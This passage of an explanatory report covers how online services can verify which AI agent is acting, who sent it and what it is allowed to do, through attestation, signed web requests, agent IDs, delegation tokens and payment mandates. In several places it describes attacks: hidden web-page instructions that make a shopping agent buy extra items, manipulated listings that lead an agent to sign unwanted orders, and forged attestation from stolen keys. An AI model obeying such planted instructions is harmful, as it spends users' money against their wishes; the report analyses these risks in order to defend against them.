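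Omega also checks each action against rules that the agent can't change. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a guitar, but the agent reads a hidden instruction to always buy guitars in pairs. A rule that allows one purchase blocks the second. A similar rule could limit how many seats the ticket-buying assistant can order. Attestation lets an outsider confirm that the rules were in force.

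The Omega prototype isn't ready for that role because it lacked the hardware barrier that should separate agents from the software supervising them, and the researchers tested it without the measured start-up. They proved mathematically that a valid report means a genuine Omega system produced the result, but the proof assumes that the hardware's reports are trustworthy.

Sokolov's design links an agent's action record to a TPM report, so that an auditor can check whether someone authorised an action and whether the approved model was running. In a small test, the checks accepted a good report and detected a swapped model, an old report and an altered outcome. But the test used a software imitation of a TPM and a made-up value in place of the model's measurement, so it shows that the procedure works but provides little evidence about the security of real hardware.

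*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) adds checks on the agent's tools and system prompt, the standing instructions that its provider gives it. These checks also ran only in simulation, without signed hardware reports, and didn't cover agents that received the request later. If the fan's assistant passed the order to a second agent, the site would need separate evidence about that agent.

### What a valid report leaves open

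An impostor could forward the ticket site's challenge to a genuine server and send back that server's valid report. The report therefore has to be tied to the connection. Omega does this by including in the report a hash of the key that sets up the encrypted connection, so the user knows that the other end is inside the protected system.

Even then, the site learns only that approved software was running on a genuine device at about that time. The report doesn't identify the principal. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want to admit only its own laptops to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. Likewise, a genuine chip in a delivery drone doesn't prove that the drone's operator is licensed. A regulator or other trusted body would have to link that chip's key to the operator.

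A report on the software at start-up also leaves out the instructions that arrive later. The same approved assistant runs whether it is buying two seats at the fan's request or twenty because of hidden text on a web page. Omega's report includes a hash of the user's input, but the hash is useful only to someone who already has the text. The fan could use it to show the site what the request was, but would give up some privacy. If a thief had signed in with the fan's password, however, the report would accurately record the thief's request.

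Good behaviour is even harder to attest. As *AI Identity* notes, the same model can respond differently to the same input, so checking what an agent is doesn't guarantee how it will behave. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verified hardware isn't enough to govern agents and calls for attestation of their capabilities. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits based on its authorised job. This is closer to what the ticket site needs, but it covers only limits that someone has written down.

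A chip also can't prove that no other copy of the agent is running. A provider can start the approved software on a thousand genuine servers, and each will produce a valid report. Someone with a stolen copy can run it on a machine that never attests. Hardware can, however, restrict the use of an agent's credential. A TPM can make a signing key usable only while its registers hold certain values, so the key stops working if the software changes, and a copy on another machine can't use it. The ticket site then only needs to check an ordinary signature, though it must trust whoever set up the key.

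### Physical attacks and leaked keys

In autumn 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on protected hardware, including TEE.fail, which affected recent Intel and AMD server processors. Some of the attacks recovered attestation keys. Birkholz and colleagues had warned that someone with such a key could forge evidence. A forged report can have a valid signature, the right measurements and a fresh nonce, even though the software is running unprotected. The verifier can reject it only if somebody discovers the leak and revokes the key.

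Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to protect against these physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Researchers who build on the hardware often exclude physical attacks too. Omega's design, for example, doesn't defend against them, or against attacks that shut the system down or side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing.

This exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre, if the relying party trusts the company that runs it. It is harder to accept for drones and robots, because their owners can take them home and may want to hide a change to the software. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys. They describe protections ranging from a Bluetooth speaker's sturdy case to specialised chips built to resist physical tampering. A regulator that wanted attestation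 from drones would have to specify the level of protection, since a valid signature doesn't show how hard the key was to steal.

All of this also depends on a few companies. The six platforms that Forough and colleagues compare come from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA, and users of the guardrail system have to trust Amazon. Sokolov accepts that attestation shifts trust to the hardware maker but doesn't remove the need for it. If one maker's keys leaked widely, relying parties might have to either reject a large share of honest agents or accept reports that could be forged.

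Verifiers can reduce this risk by trusting fewer devices. Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that stores the keys of particular devices instead of accepting every device a manufacturer vouches for. A regulator could keep a list of keys for licensed drones. An attacker could not then use a key stolen from an unlisted device of the same make to impersonate a licensed drone, although the regulator would still have to trust the chips in the licensed drones.

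### Approved software that keeps changing

A verifier also needs an up-to-date list of measurements of the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to AI that assesses funding applications, notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current this list is. TCG (2025) explains that a software update makes earlier evidence stale, and that the new version may fail the check until somebody adds its measurements to the list.

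Agents could make this a constant problem, because providers can change the model, tools or system prompt at any time. Suppose a provider releases an update every day and a regulator needs a week to review each one. The newest approved version will always be about a week old, so the provider would have to delay its updates, including security fixes, or run software that fails the check. If the ticket site accepted unlisted versions to avoid turning customers away, it would also let in altered ones.

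The verifier can avoid this by approving the signer instead of each version. It then accepts any software signed by the provider, so an update needs no new entry. But the provider could sign a version with a security flaw, or one that no regulator has seen. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* recommends recording both the signer and the exact version where specific software may need to be revoked. The verifier could then accept routine updates and still block a version known to be bad.

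The approved values on the list usually come from the manufacturer, though TCG warns that manufacturers may not be the most trusted source for them. A match shows only that the running software is the same as the listed software, so if nobody independent has inspected a provider's secret code, attestation can't prove that the code is any good. Jin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by making the guardrail public, though the rest of the agent remains private.

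### Recognising a chip without tracking it

Each TPM has a unique built-in identity, which raises the same tracking problem as a permanent vehicle certificate. TCG therefore discourages using that identity directly. A certificate authority checks the chip and certifies that a separate attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, without identifying which one. The chip can use different keys for different services, so the ticket site and a clothes shop can't match their records by comparing keys.

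The authority may still be able to connect the keys, because it received evidence of the chip's identity when it certified them. Direct anonymous attestation offers more privacy by letting a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is.

The content of a report can also list the exact software on a device, which could reveal something about the user or show an attacker that the device has a known weakness. The passport model reduces this risk because the detailed evidence goes only to the verifier, and the ticket site gets just the verdict.

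If attestation were fully anonymous, the ticket site couldn't tell whether fifty orders came from fifty devices or from one, as with a car's 20 certificates. If each device used a separate key for each service, the site could recognise a returning device, provided it kept using the same key. But counting devices wouldn't enforce a limit of four tickets per person, because many fans' assistants may run on one cloud server, and a broker can rent many servers.

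## How can an agent prove online who sent it?

One cloud server may run thousands of fans' assistants at once, so evidence about the server doesn't tell a ticket site which assistant placed an order. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving every instance its own ID. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and some attributes, meaning any facts that could help someone decide whether to deal with the instance. The identifier would have two halves:

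system identifier : instance identifier

All copies of an assistant would share the first half, and each would have its own second half. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested three attributes: the system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it.

The links are meant for agents that start other agents. In one scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this anyway by tracing network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

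The provider would issue the IDs, since it can see when a user starts a new chat. A saved chat would keep its ID when the user reopened it. If the user split a conversation into two branches, each branch would get its own ID. But the provider would miss some new instances, such as a system that a user built by combining two of the provider's instances.

### Why an agent would carry an ID

Chan and colleagues expected the parties that agents deal with to push for agent IDs. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transaction. Online services could slow down visitors that failed a CAPTCHA and had no ID. HTTPS had set a precedent by becoming normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

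They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents spend money or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs. They were cautious partly because people who run their own agents have no provider to issue an ID, so a strict rule could lock them out. They also worried that outsiders could use IDs to track an agent across services, much as websites use cookies to track a browser.

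The attributes could also be wrong. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. Users could lend out their IDs or hand over whatever their agents bought with them, so even a perfect ID wouldn't stop a ticket broker from paying other people to have their assistants buy seats.

### How a signed web request works

Web Bot Auth, an IETF project, has since put part of this idea into practice, but it identifies the provider's service instead of the instance. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current design, which works like this:

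1. The provider creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. Before the agent contacts the ticket site, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the ticket site's domain or the full address of the page, as well as the address of the provider's directory.
3. The software adds the current time, an expiry time and a hash that identifies the public key. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
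4. The ticket site fetches the directory over HTTPS and picks out the key that matches the hash.
5. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.

Until the site has completed the fourth and fifth steps, the directory's address is no more reliable than a user-agent string, because any program can send any address. After that, the site can use the address as the agent's name, either to log its visits or to block it. The provider can replace its keys and keep the same name.

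Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. That is long for a ticket sale, particularly because the minimum signature covers so little. If the agent signs only the domain and the directory's address, anyone who obtains the signature can reuse it for a different request to the same site until it expires. The agent can narrow the signature by also signing other parts:

| Extra part | What it fixes |
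|---|---|
| Method | Whether the agent is fetching a page or submitting something |
| Path | Which page or resource the request is for |
| Query | Details in the web address, such as a search term or date |
| Hash of the body | The content the agent submits, such as an order form |

The number of seats would normally be in the request body, so a minimum signature wouldn't prove how many the agent ordered. HTTPS should protect the order in transit, but the site couldn't later use the signature to settle a dispute about what the agent ordered. Meunier and Major left signing the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

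The site can ask for a stronger signature, such as one with a nonce. A ticket site could sensibly accept the minimum while an agent browses, then require a fresh signature over the whole order at checkout.

The design has no mechanism for revoking keys. If a key leaks, the provider can remove it from the directory, but a site that has stored the key may keep accepting it until its copy expires, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's sample directory.

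### Who signs and who checks

The charter of the IETF's working group, *Web Bot Auth* (2025), covers automated clients that want to prove they belong to a particular company, developer or product. The first request for an IETF session on the subject, also titled *Web Bot Auth*, excluded most uses by AI agents because they were more complicated. The narrow scope was meant to let the group finish quickly.

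IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group's official history, gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for sending the authentication standard to the IETF's steering group for approval, but the working group only adopted its first draft on 1 September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change.

Companies are using the protocol anyway. OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* describes a growing list of major crawlers that sign theirs. Most websites don't need to write their own checks, because Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai verify signatures for the sites behind their networks. Akamai then lets each customer decide whether to allow, delay or block the agent. This could help with DataDome's complaint that most sites fail to verify agents, because one company can turn on checking for many sites. It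 also gives a few network companies a lot of influence over which agents get recognised.

Good adoption figures are scarce. In the review of 30 prominent agents from 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Meunier and Major list more than a dozen implementations of the protocol, all based on earlier drafts. Four use the most recent of those drafts, and all four come from Cloudflare's code. The rest use an older draft, and the format has changed since then.

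While signing remains optional, a missing signature is weak evidence. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request doesn't show that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. A site can conclude more if it knows that a provider signs every request. If the provider in Cequence's marketplace case had promised to do so, the marketplace could have rejected all the visits that falsely used its agent's name. Signing wouldn't have exposed the agent at the telecom carrier, because that agent didn't use any agent's name.

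### What the ticket site learns

Suppose 5,000 fans use the same provider's assistant to buy concert tickets, and so does a broker with 200 accounts at that provider. All of their requests can carry valid signatures made with the same key. The ticket site can tell only that the requests came from someone with access to that key, not which ones came from the broker, so it can't use the signature to enforce a limit of four seats per customer. If it blocks all requests signed in the provider's name, it also turns away the 5,000 fans.

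Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for separate agents, but their example is a company with two agents that it wants sites to tell apart. They advise against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could use it to track that person. They also advise sites to limit how many keys they accept from one directory, so giving every instance its own key in the provider's directory could cause problems.

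A more practical option is for the provider to add an instance identifier to each request and sign it along with the rest. The protocol allows extra signed fields, so a request could include an ID like the one Chan and colleagues proposed. The working group also planned to finish a standard for passing on more information about bots by the same April deadline. An instance identifier would let the site complain about one session. But the site would have to trust the provider to assign the identifiers honestly, and perhaps only the provider could tell that 200 accounts belonged to one broker.

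The provider's name can also mislead, because a scammer could register a domain that resembles a well-known provider's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. An agent with a bad reputation can also move to a new address and start again. Meunier and Major accept these weaknesses because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

Signing requests is harder for agents that run on people's own computers. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, contacts shops directly from the user's machine. To sign those requests, the provider could install its private key on every customer's computer, where someone might copy it, or have the browser request each signature from the provider's servers. People who run their own agents could publish a public key on their own website, which partly solves the problem Chan and colleagues raised. But a ticket site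 would have little reason to trust an unfamiliar address, and the address might reveal who the person is.

Some sites may not need to know who sent an agent. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to admit wanted bots and limit their traffic without linking a request to a specific sender. That could suit a news site worried about overload, but a ticket site would still need another way to find out who was responsible for a disputed order.

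### Agent cards and Visa's protocol

A valid signature doesn't show what an agent is for. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a file in which the provider states its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate, along with its keys. A site could then notice if a shopping assistant sent 100 times as many requests as its provider stated, but it would still be relying on the provider's own description.

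The card and the anonymous scheme are both individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit. The IETF states in a notice on such drafts that it doesn't endorse them and that they have "no formal standing" in its standards process. Web Bot Auth also began as an individual draft, and an earlier version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026), still carries the notice.

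Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents from different companies work together, instead uses cards to describe agents that offer services, including what they can do and how to contact them. If the ticket site had its own sales agent, the fan's assistant would read that agent's card before placing an order, but the sales agent couldn't learn from the card who had sent the assistant. According to *AI Identity*, A2A uses signatures so that a reader can detect changes, but it leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols.

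*AI Identity* reviewed ten standards and similar documents, and rated only SPIFFE, together with related IETF work, as ready for production. SPIFFE gives each running process a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it is running, so it can tell apart thousands of copies of the same agent. This is close to what Chan and colleagues wanted. But SPIFFE identifies the process, not the customer or the permission behind an order, and an outside ticket site would need a reason to trust the authority that issued the certificate.

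Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signed web request, but Visa approves the agents that take part. A shop can therefore rely on Visa's vetting instead of judging an unfamiliar provider. The agent can also send signed information to help the shop recognise a returning customer and take payment. Visa's approval covers the agent in general and does not show that the customer agreed to a particular purchase.

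### Decentralised identifiers

These schemes all depend on a company or a web domain to name the agent. A decentralised identifier, or DID, is meant to avoid that dependence. In the usual design for agents, the software derives the identifier from its own public key. The identifier leads to a document that lists the key, often through a blockchain that no single company controls. The ticket site checks an agent's DID by having the agent sign a fresh challenge and testing the signature with the listed key.

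Anyone can create a DID, so a new one doesn't show who is behind the agent. A broker could create 200 DIDs as easily as 200 accounts, apart from any registration fee. The DID is useful to the ticket site only if someone the site trusts issues a credential linking it to a person or company.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines impersonation formally for agents with DIDs. Suppose agent X presents an identifier v and a signature s. In simplified notation, X is impersonating another agent if

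check(v, s) = true and owner(v) ≠ X

The signature is valid for the identifier, but the identifier belongs to someone else. The researchers prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of being accepted by the system as a registered agent. The attacker has to forge a signature if it presents the real agent's identifier, and if it presents its own, the registry returns the attacker's record.

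The proof needs three assumptions:

- The attacker doesn't have the real agent's private key.
- Nobody can forge a signature without that key.
- No two agents have the same identifier.

The researchers add that the site must look up the identifier in the registry's final, agreed records, or an attacker could interfere with the lookup instead of the signature. These assumptions are reasonable for a counterfeit agent, but the first one excludes a clone that holds a copied key. The ticket site also has to know which identifier to expect. In the researchers' example, a rival bot proves its own identity but tells a trading partner that it is a more reputable agent. The partner can use the registry to detect the lie, but only by comparing the two agents' identifiers.

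The framework also records a hash of the agent's model, but the hash doesn't prove that the agent is running that model. Nobody can recheck it while the agent is running, because the model's weights stay private. The proof against impersonation doesn't use the hash, and every agent built from the same release may have the same one.

The researchers therefore suggest watching for changes in behaviour. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and they set the alarm at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds would trigger it, but a replacement model that was only 30 milliseconds slower would not. A slow network could also set off a false alarm. Attestation, which needs trusted hardware, would give more direct evidence of which model had loaded, but the researchers leave it out so that the framework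 can work on more machines.

### An identifier for the owner

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, comes closest to naming the person or organisation behind every request. This is another individual draft with no formal standing, and its current version was due to expire on 3 December 2026. It belongs to a family of proposals for a new agent protocol, and derives an agent's identifier from its founding document:

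Agent-ID = SHA-256(founding document)

The founding document names the agent's owner, so a change of owner requires a new document and produces a new Agent-ID. Every request would also carry an Owner-ID, which leads to a record of the owner's legal identity. Each record of an action would include a hash of the agent's previous record, so an auditor could notice a record missing from the middle of the sequence.

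For the concert order, this could, unlike Web Bot Auth, give the ticket site a specific party to hold responsible. But the Owner-ID identifies whoever registered the agent, so if the provider registered one agent for all its customers, the site would again learn only the provider's name. If each fan registered their own agent, sites could recognise the same fan across purchases.

An Agent-ID is also just 64 characters that anyone can copy. Hood relies on a companion draft to put the ID in a certificate, which the site would have to check. The site would also have to trust that the platform that issued the founding document had confirmed who the owner was.

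## How can an agent prove what it is allowed to do?

Even when a ticket site knows which fan sent an agent, it still has to find out whether the fan agreed to this order. Websites already have a common way to give software limited permission. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act on a person's account at another without learning the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. For a fan's account at the ticket site, it would work roughly like this:

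1. The shopping assistant sends the fan to the site's authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The fan signs in there and approves the list.
3. The server issues an access token, which has a scope (what the holder may do, such as "view orders" or "buy tickets") and an expiry time.
4. The assistant sends the token with each request.
5. The site checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scope covers the request.

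Giving the assistant a token is much better than handing over a password, because the fan can cancel the token without locking themselves out, and the site can distinguish the assistant's requests from the fan's own.

Agents already use OAuth to some extent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, includes OAuth as an option. But *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

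### Where a fixed scope falls short

A user can approve a scope that fits an ordinary program because its developer decides in advance what it will request, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It can process them locally or send them to another company's hosted service, but permission to read the records doesn't include permission to share them.

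For the concert, a scope of "buy tickets" lets the agent buy two seats or twenty, at any price. A queued purchase can also go through after the fan has changed their mind, and an agent that never received a confirmation may try again and buy a second pair.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, express the gap as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

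Delegate(fan, agent, "buy tickets") ⇏ Authorized(this order)

One proposal is for an agent to prove that each request it makes satisfies the current policy. A zero-knowledge proof would let it do this without revealing private details. The prototype doesn't yet cover the circumstances of the request, and the proposal leaves open how to ensure that a system carries out the same action it approved.

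OAuth also works poorly when an agent passes work to another agent. Only the authorization server can narrow a token, so an assistant must go back to the server to give a helper less power. Prakash adds that exchanging one token for another leaves no record of the original chain. This slightly overstates the problem, because the token exchange standard has an optional field for earlier agents in the chain. However, under the standard, services should not base access decisions on those earlier agents.

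### Three tokens that belong together

South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard that many "sign in with" buttons use. The fan signs in to an identity provider, registers the assistant there and then signs a permission for it. The ticket site receives three tokens:

| Token | What it establishes | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the fan is | The identity provider |
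| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, and possibly its abilities and limits | The agent's owner, through registration |
| Delegation token | What the fan allows, and until when | The fan, who signs it |

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by hash, so nobody can attach the fan's permission to a different agent. The result is only as reliable as the evidence of the fan's identity, which might be just an email account.

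The fan also has to state the limits. Plain language is easy to write, but "good seats, nothing too expensive" could mean many things, and a hijacked model may ignore it. South and colleagues therefore don't consider plain language reliable enough on its own. They propose having a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, which the fan reviews and ordinary software enforces.

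One recommendation is to restrict which resources an agent can access before restricting which tasks it can perform, because a system can list its files, accounts and payment cards more easily than everything an agent might do with them. Even if the agent is misled, it can't access a card that the rules exclude.

South and colleagues left testing the translation of instructions into rules to future work. Testing matters because software enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. If "two seats for $200" becomes $200 per seat, only the fan is likely to notice. Frequent approval requests make the fan less likely to notice, since people start clicking "yes" without reading.

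### Permissions that can only shrink

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, lets an agent weaken its own permission before passing it on, with no need to contact a server. The permission is a chain of signed blocks. In Prakash's example, a person lets a coordinating agent search and send email, with a budget of $5, a limit of three delegations and 30 minutes to finish. The agent adds a block that lets a research agent only search, with a budget of $1. The research agent sends both blocks to the search service, which checks the signatures and confirms that each permission fits inside the one before:

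permission₀ ⊇ permission₁ ⊇ permission₂ …

An agent can add a block but can't alter an earlier one without invalidating that block's signature. Each delegation must also include a reason, for auditors to read later. The last agent can add a record of the result and its cost, but by default this record is self-reported.

In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, 100 each of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed chains with too many delegations and delegations without a reason, because they have no rules about either. The test therefore shows that AIP enforces its own rules, and repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence.

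In ten runs with a live language model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took 2.75 seconds. Everything ran on one computer, so the figure doesn't include delays between companies' networks.

AIP has two gaps that matter for shopping. Its budget limits each token, but the verifier doesn't add up what the agent has already spent, so an agent could spend the full amount at two shops. It also has no working system for cancelling tokens. Prakash relies instead on tokens that expire in under an hour, but someone who copied one could reuse it until it expired unless the connection had other protection.

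### How much of the chain to check

Researchers disagree about what each link in a delegation chain has to prove. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from responsibility, arguing that an agent that hires another agent has to check its work and remains responsible for it. Software can't pay damages, so a claim would have to reach the people or companies behind the agents, which makes it important to know who really delegated to whom.

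*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record a delegation between companies. In two of them, only the receiving company signs, so anyone who stole that company's key could forge a delegation. The third prevents this by also requiring the delegating company's signature.

The receiver then has to decide how many signatures to check. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes agents that check only the previous sender's signature from agents that check every signature back to the user. Checking only one takes less work, but a ticket site that did this would have to trust the last agent to have passed on the fan's limits correctly.

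*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026; a different Zhou from the survey's) proposes verifying agents' behaviour as well. Each agent should be able to show that it ran the model it declared, either by using trusted hardware or by letting someone rerun its recorded inputs. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain breaks end-to-end verification for every agent after it.

Suppose agent A finds a concert for a fan, agent B picks the seat and agent C pays. If nobody can verify B, a perfect record of C's work shows only that C paid for the seat B named. No check on C can show whether B picked that seat honestly or steered the fan to a worse one.

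The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't undermine AIP's signatures. The ticket site can still confirm that the fan's spending limit reached C unchanged, but not that the agents spent the money as the fan would have wanted.

Rerunning an agent is also an imperfect check, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistent they were. Even a consistent model leaves some doubt. If an agent passes n random checks, the share of its work that differs from the declared model could still be as high as

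ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 100 checks and α = 0.05, ε is about 3%. In chains of 5 to 20 agents, Zhou's full system detected all seven simulated attacks as they happened, with no false alarms and less than 0.02% extra time. Seven is a small number of attacks to generalise from.

*SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, goes further and tries to check whether each step still serves the user's original purpose. It uses fixed rules for permissions and a language model to judge intent. At first the model caught only 1.7% of malicious delegations, but training it on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%. Other checks caught what the intent check missed, so the whole system caught every attack in a set of 516 scenarios, with no false alarms. But the intent check did worse when attackers cleverly reworded their requests, which supports South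 and colleagues' preference for structured limits.

### Signed payment mandates

The same approach is furthest along in payments, where a few numbers can express much of what the customer wants. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorized. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds, and each has an open and a closed form:

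| Mandate | Open form, before the agent shops | Closed form, for a finished order |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the seller | Limits on what the agent may buy | The exact order |
| Payment mandate, for the companies handling payment | Limits such as a budget and allowed cards | The exact amount |

If the fan is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases while the fan is away:

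1. The fan approves the open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. The mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs the order.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates, which both contain a hash of the seller's signed order.
4. The company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for this order.
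5. The seller checks the checkout mandate and takes payment. Both sides issue receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The shared hash stops anyone from using approval of one order to pay for another. Unlike Visa's approval of an agent, AP2 can therefore provide evidence that the customer authorized this purchase or at least set limits that allow it.

That evidence has a weakness because the agent decides what to buy before it signs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of setup. They found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The mandates protect an order once someone has signed it, but not the product listings and messages that shaped it, so a manipulated agent can validly sign for something the fan never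 wanted.

In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, formed a working group on agents and accepted Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points for payment standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people give consent and delegate, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence that they did so.

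### A $200 ticket, link by link

Suppose a fan authorizes a shopping agent to buy one ticket for up to $200 by Friday. The agent finds a seat and asks a second agent to make the payment. AP2's current version doesn't cover delegation between agents, so this example combines AP2's signed order with permissions that shrink at each handoff, like AIP's.

The fan's permission names the shopping agent's key. The shopping agent signs a second permission, which lets the payment agent pay for this one order, up to $200, within ten minutes. The payment agent signs a request to pay and sends everything to the seller, which checks each link:

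| Check | Total of $180 | Total of $240 |
|---|---|---|
| The fan signed the first permission | Pass | Pass |
| The agent named there signed the second permission | Pass | Pass |
| The second permission is no wider than the first | Pass | Pass |
| The agent named in the second permission signed this payment request, for this exact order | Pass | Pass |
| Both permissions are current, and nobody has cancelled or already used them | Pass | Pass |
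| The total is within both limits | Pass | **Fail: $240 is more than $200** |

If the ticket costs $240, only the price check fails. Every signature is genuine, so a seller that checked only identities would sell the ticket. If the shopping agent wrote $240 into the second permission, the third check would fail too, because that permission would allow more than the fan's. The seller also has to compare the total, including fees, with the limit, since a $180 ticket with $60 in fees costs $240.

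In AP2 itself, the seller might never see that the $240 payment exceeds the budget. The AP2 overview puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment side, so the company supplying the payment details should refuse the payment before the seller receives any money.

Two of the other checks are harder than they look. To check the fan's signature, the seller needs the fan's public key. Without it, the seller has to trust that the agent's provider obtained the fan's approval. A second ticket site also can't tell that the agent has already bought the fan's one ticket from the first. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the same open mandate again unless the first attempt fails, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule. Somebody who sees both purchases, such as the wallet company, therefore has to keep count of the tickets bought.

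The Friday deadline is also awkward because it could be days away, and AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour. The fan's device would have to keep issuing new tokens, or the system would need a reliable way to cancel a long-lived permission.

### NIST's project

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask several of the same questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They suggest uses in office work, security analysis and software development for the first stage, which covers only agents inside organisations. A later stage might cover public-facing agents like the ticket buyer.

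The paper mostly names existing standards. Besides OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and SPIFFE, it lists SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which bases permissions on attributes of users and resources and supports delegation. Using existing standards could make adoption easier, since many organisations already run some of them, but it doesn't settle the harder problem of authorizing an agent that moves from one company's systems to another's.

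The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November about the planned demonstration project. Most recently, NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, posted a summary of the comments to a new online resource hub, but it has not yet published a draft project description.

In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, which included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability.

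### Know Your Agent

Organisations that deal with the public can't wait for these standards, and some agents will never present any evidence. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, therefore recommends two sets of protections. When an agent presents evidence, the service should check who runs it and what the person allowed, and keep a record. Before any consequential action, the service should also apply its own safeguards:

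- a spending cap or another limit on the action
- a fresh request for the person to confirm
- a receipt
- a way to undo the result.

These safeguards work even when an agent declares nothing, because they depend on the action and the account, which the service can see. In the Amazon dispute, a cap on the customer's account would have applied to both the customer and the software. A confirmation request on the fan's phone can stop an unwanted order even if the ticket site hasn't detected that an agent placed it. If the order goes through, the receipt alerts the fan, who can then reverse it.

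Loosemore advises services to treat a signed-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person is clicking. One of the briefing's diagrams gives a less careful rule, "No signature, no entry". A service can enforce that rule on a separate channel for agents, but an agent using the customer's own browser enters through the ordinary login, where nobody expects a signature.

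The safeguards are also less precise than a signed permission. If the agent never presents the fan's $200 limit, the site can enforce only its own cap. With a cap of $500, the $240 ticket purchase would go through unless the fan rejected it at confirmation or cancelled it afterwards. The confirmation request has to reach the fan directly, because an agent with access to the fan's messages could approve its own order. Some purchases are also hard to undo, such as a ticket for a concert that has already taken place.

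Loosemore doesn't know whether the methods developed for payments will suit benefits, health or housing, and warns that they won't solve every problem AI brings. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them. Better proof of permission would do little to reduce these objections, because the residents may well have authorized every one.

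## Which governments register AI agents, and what does registration prove?

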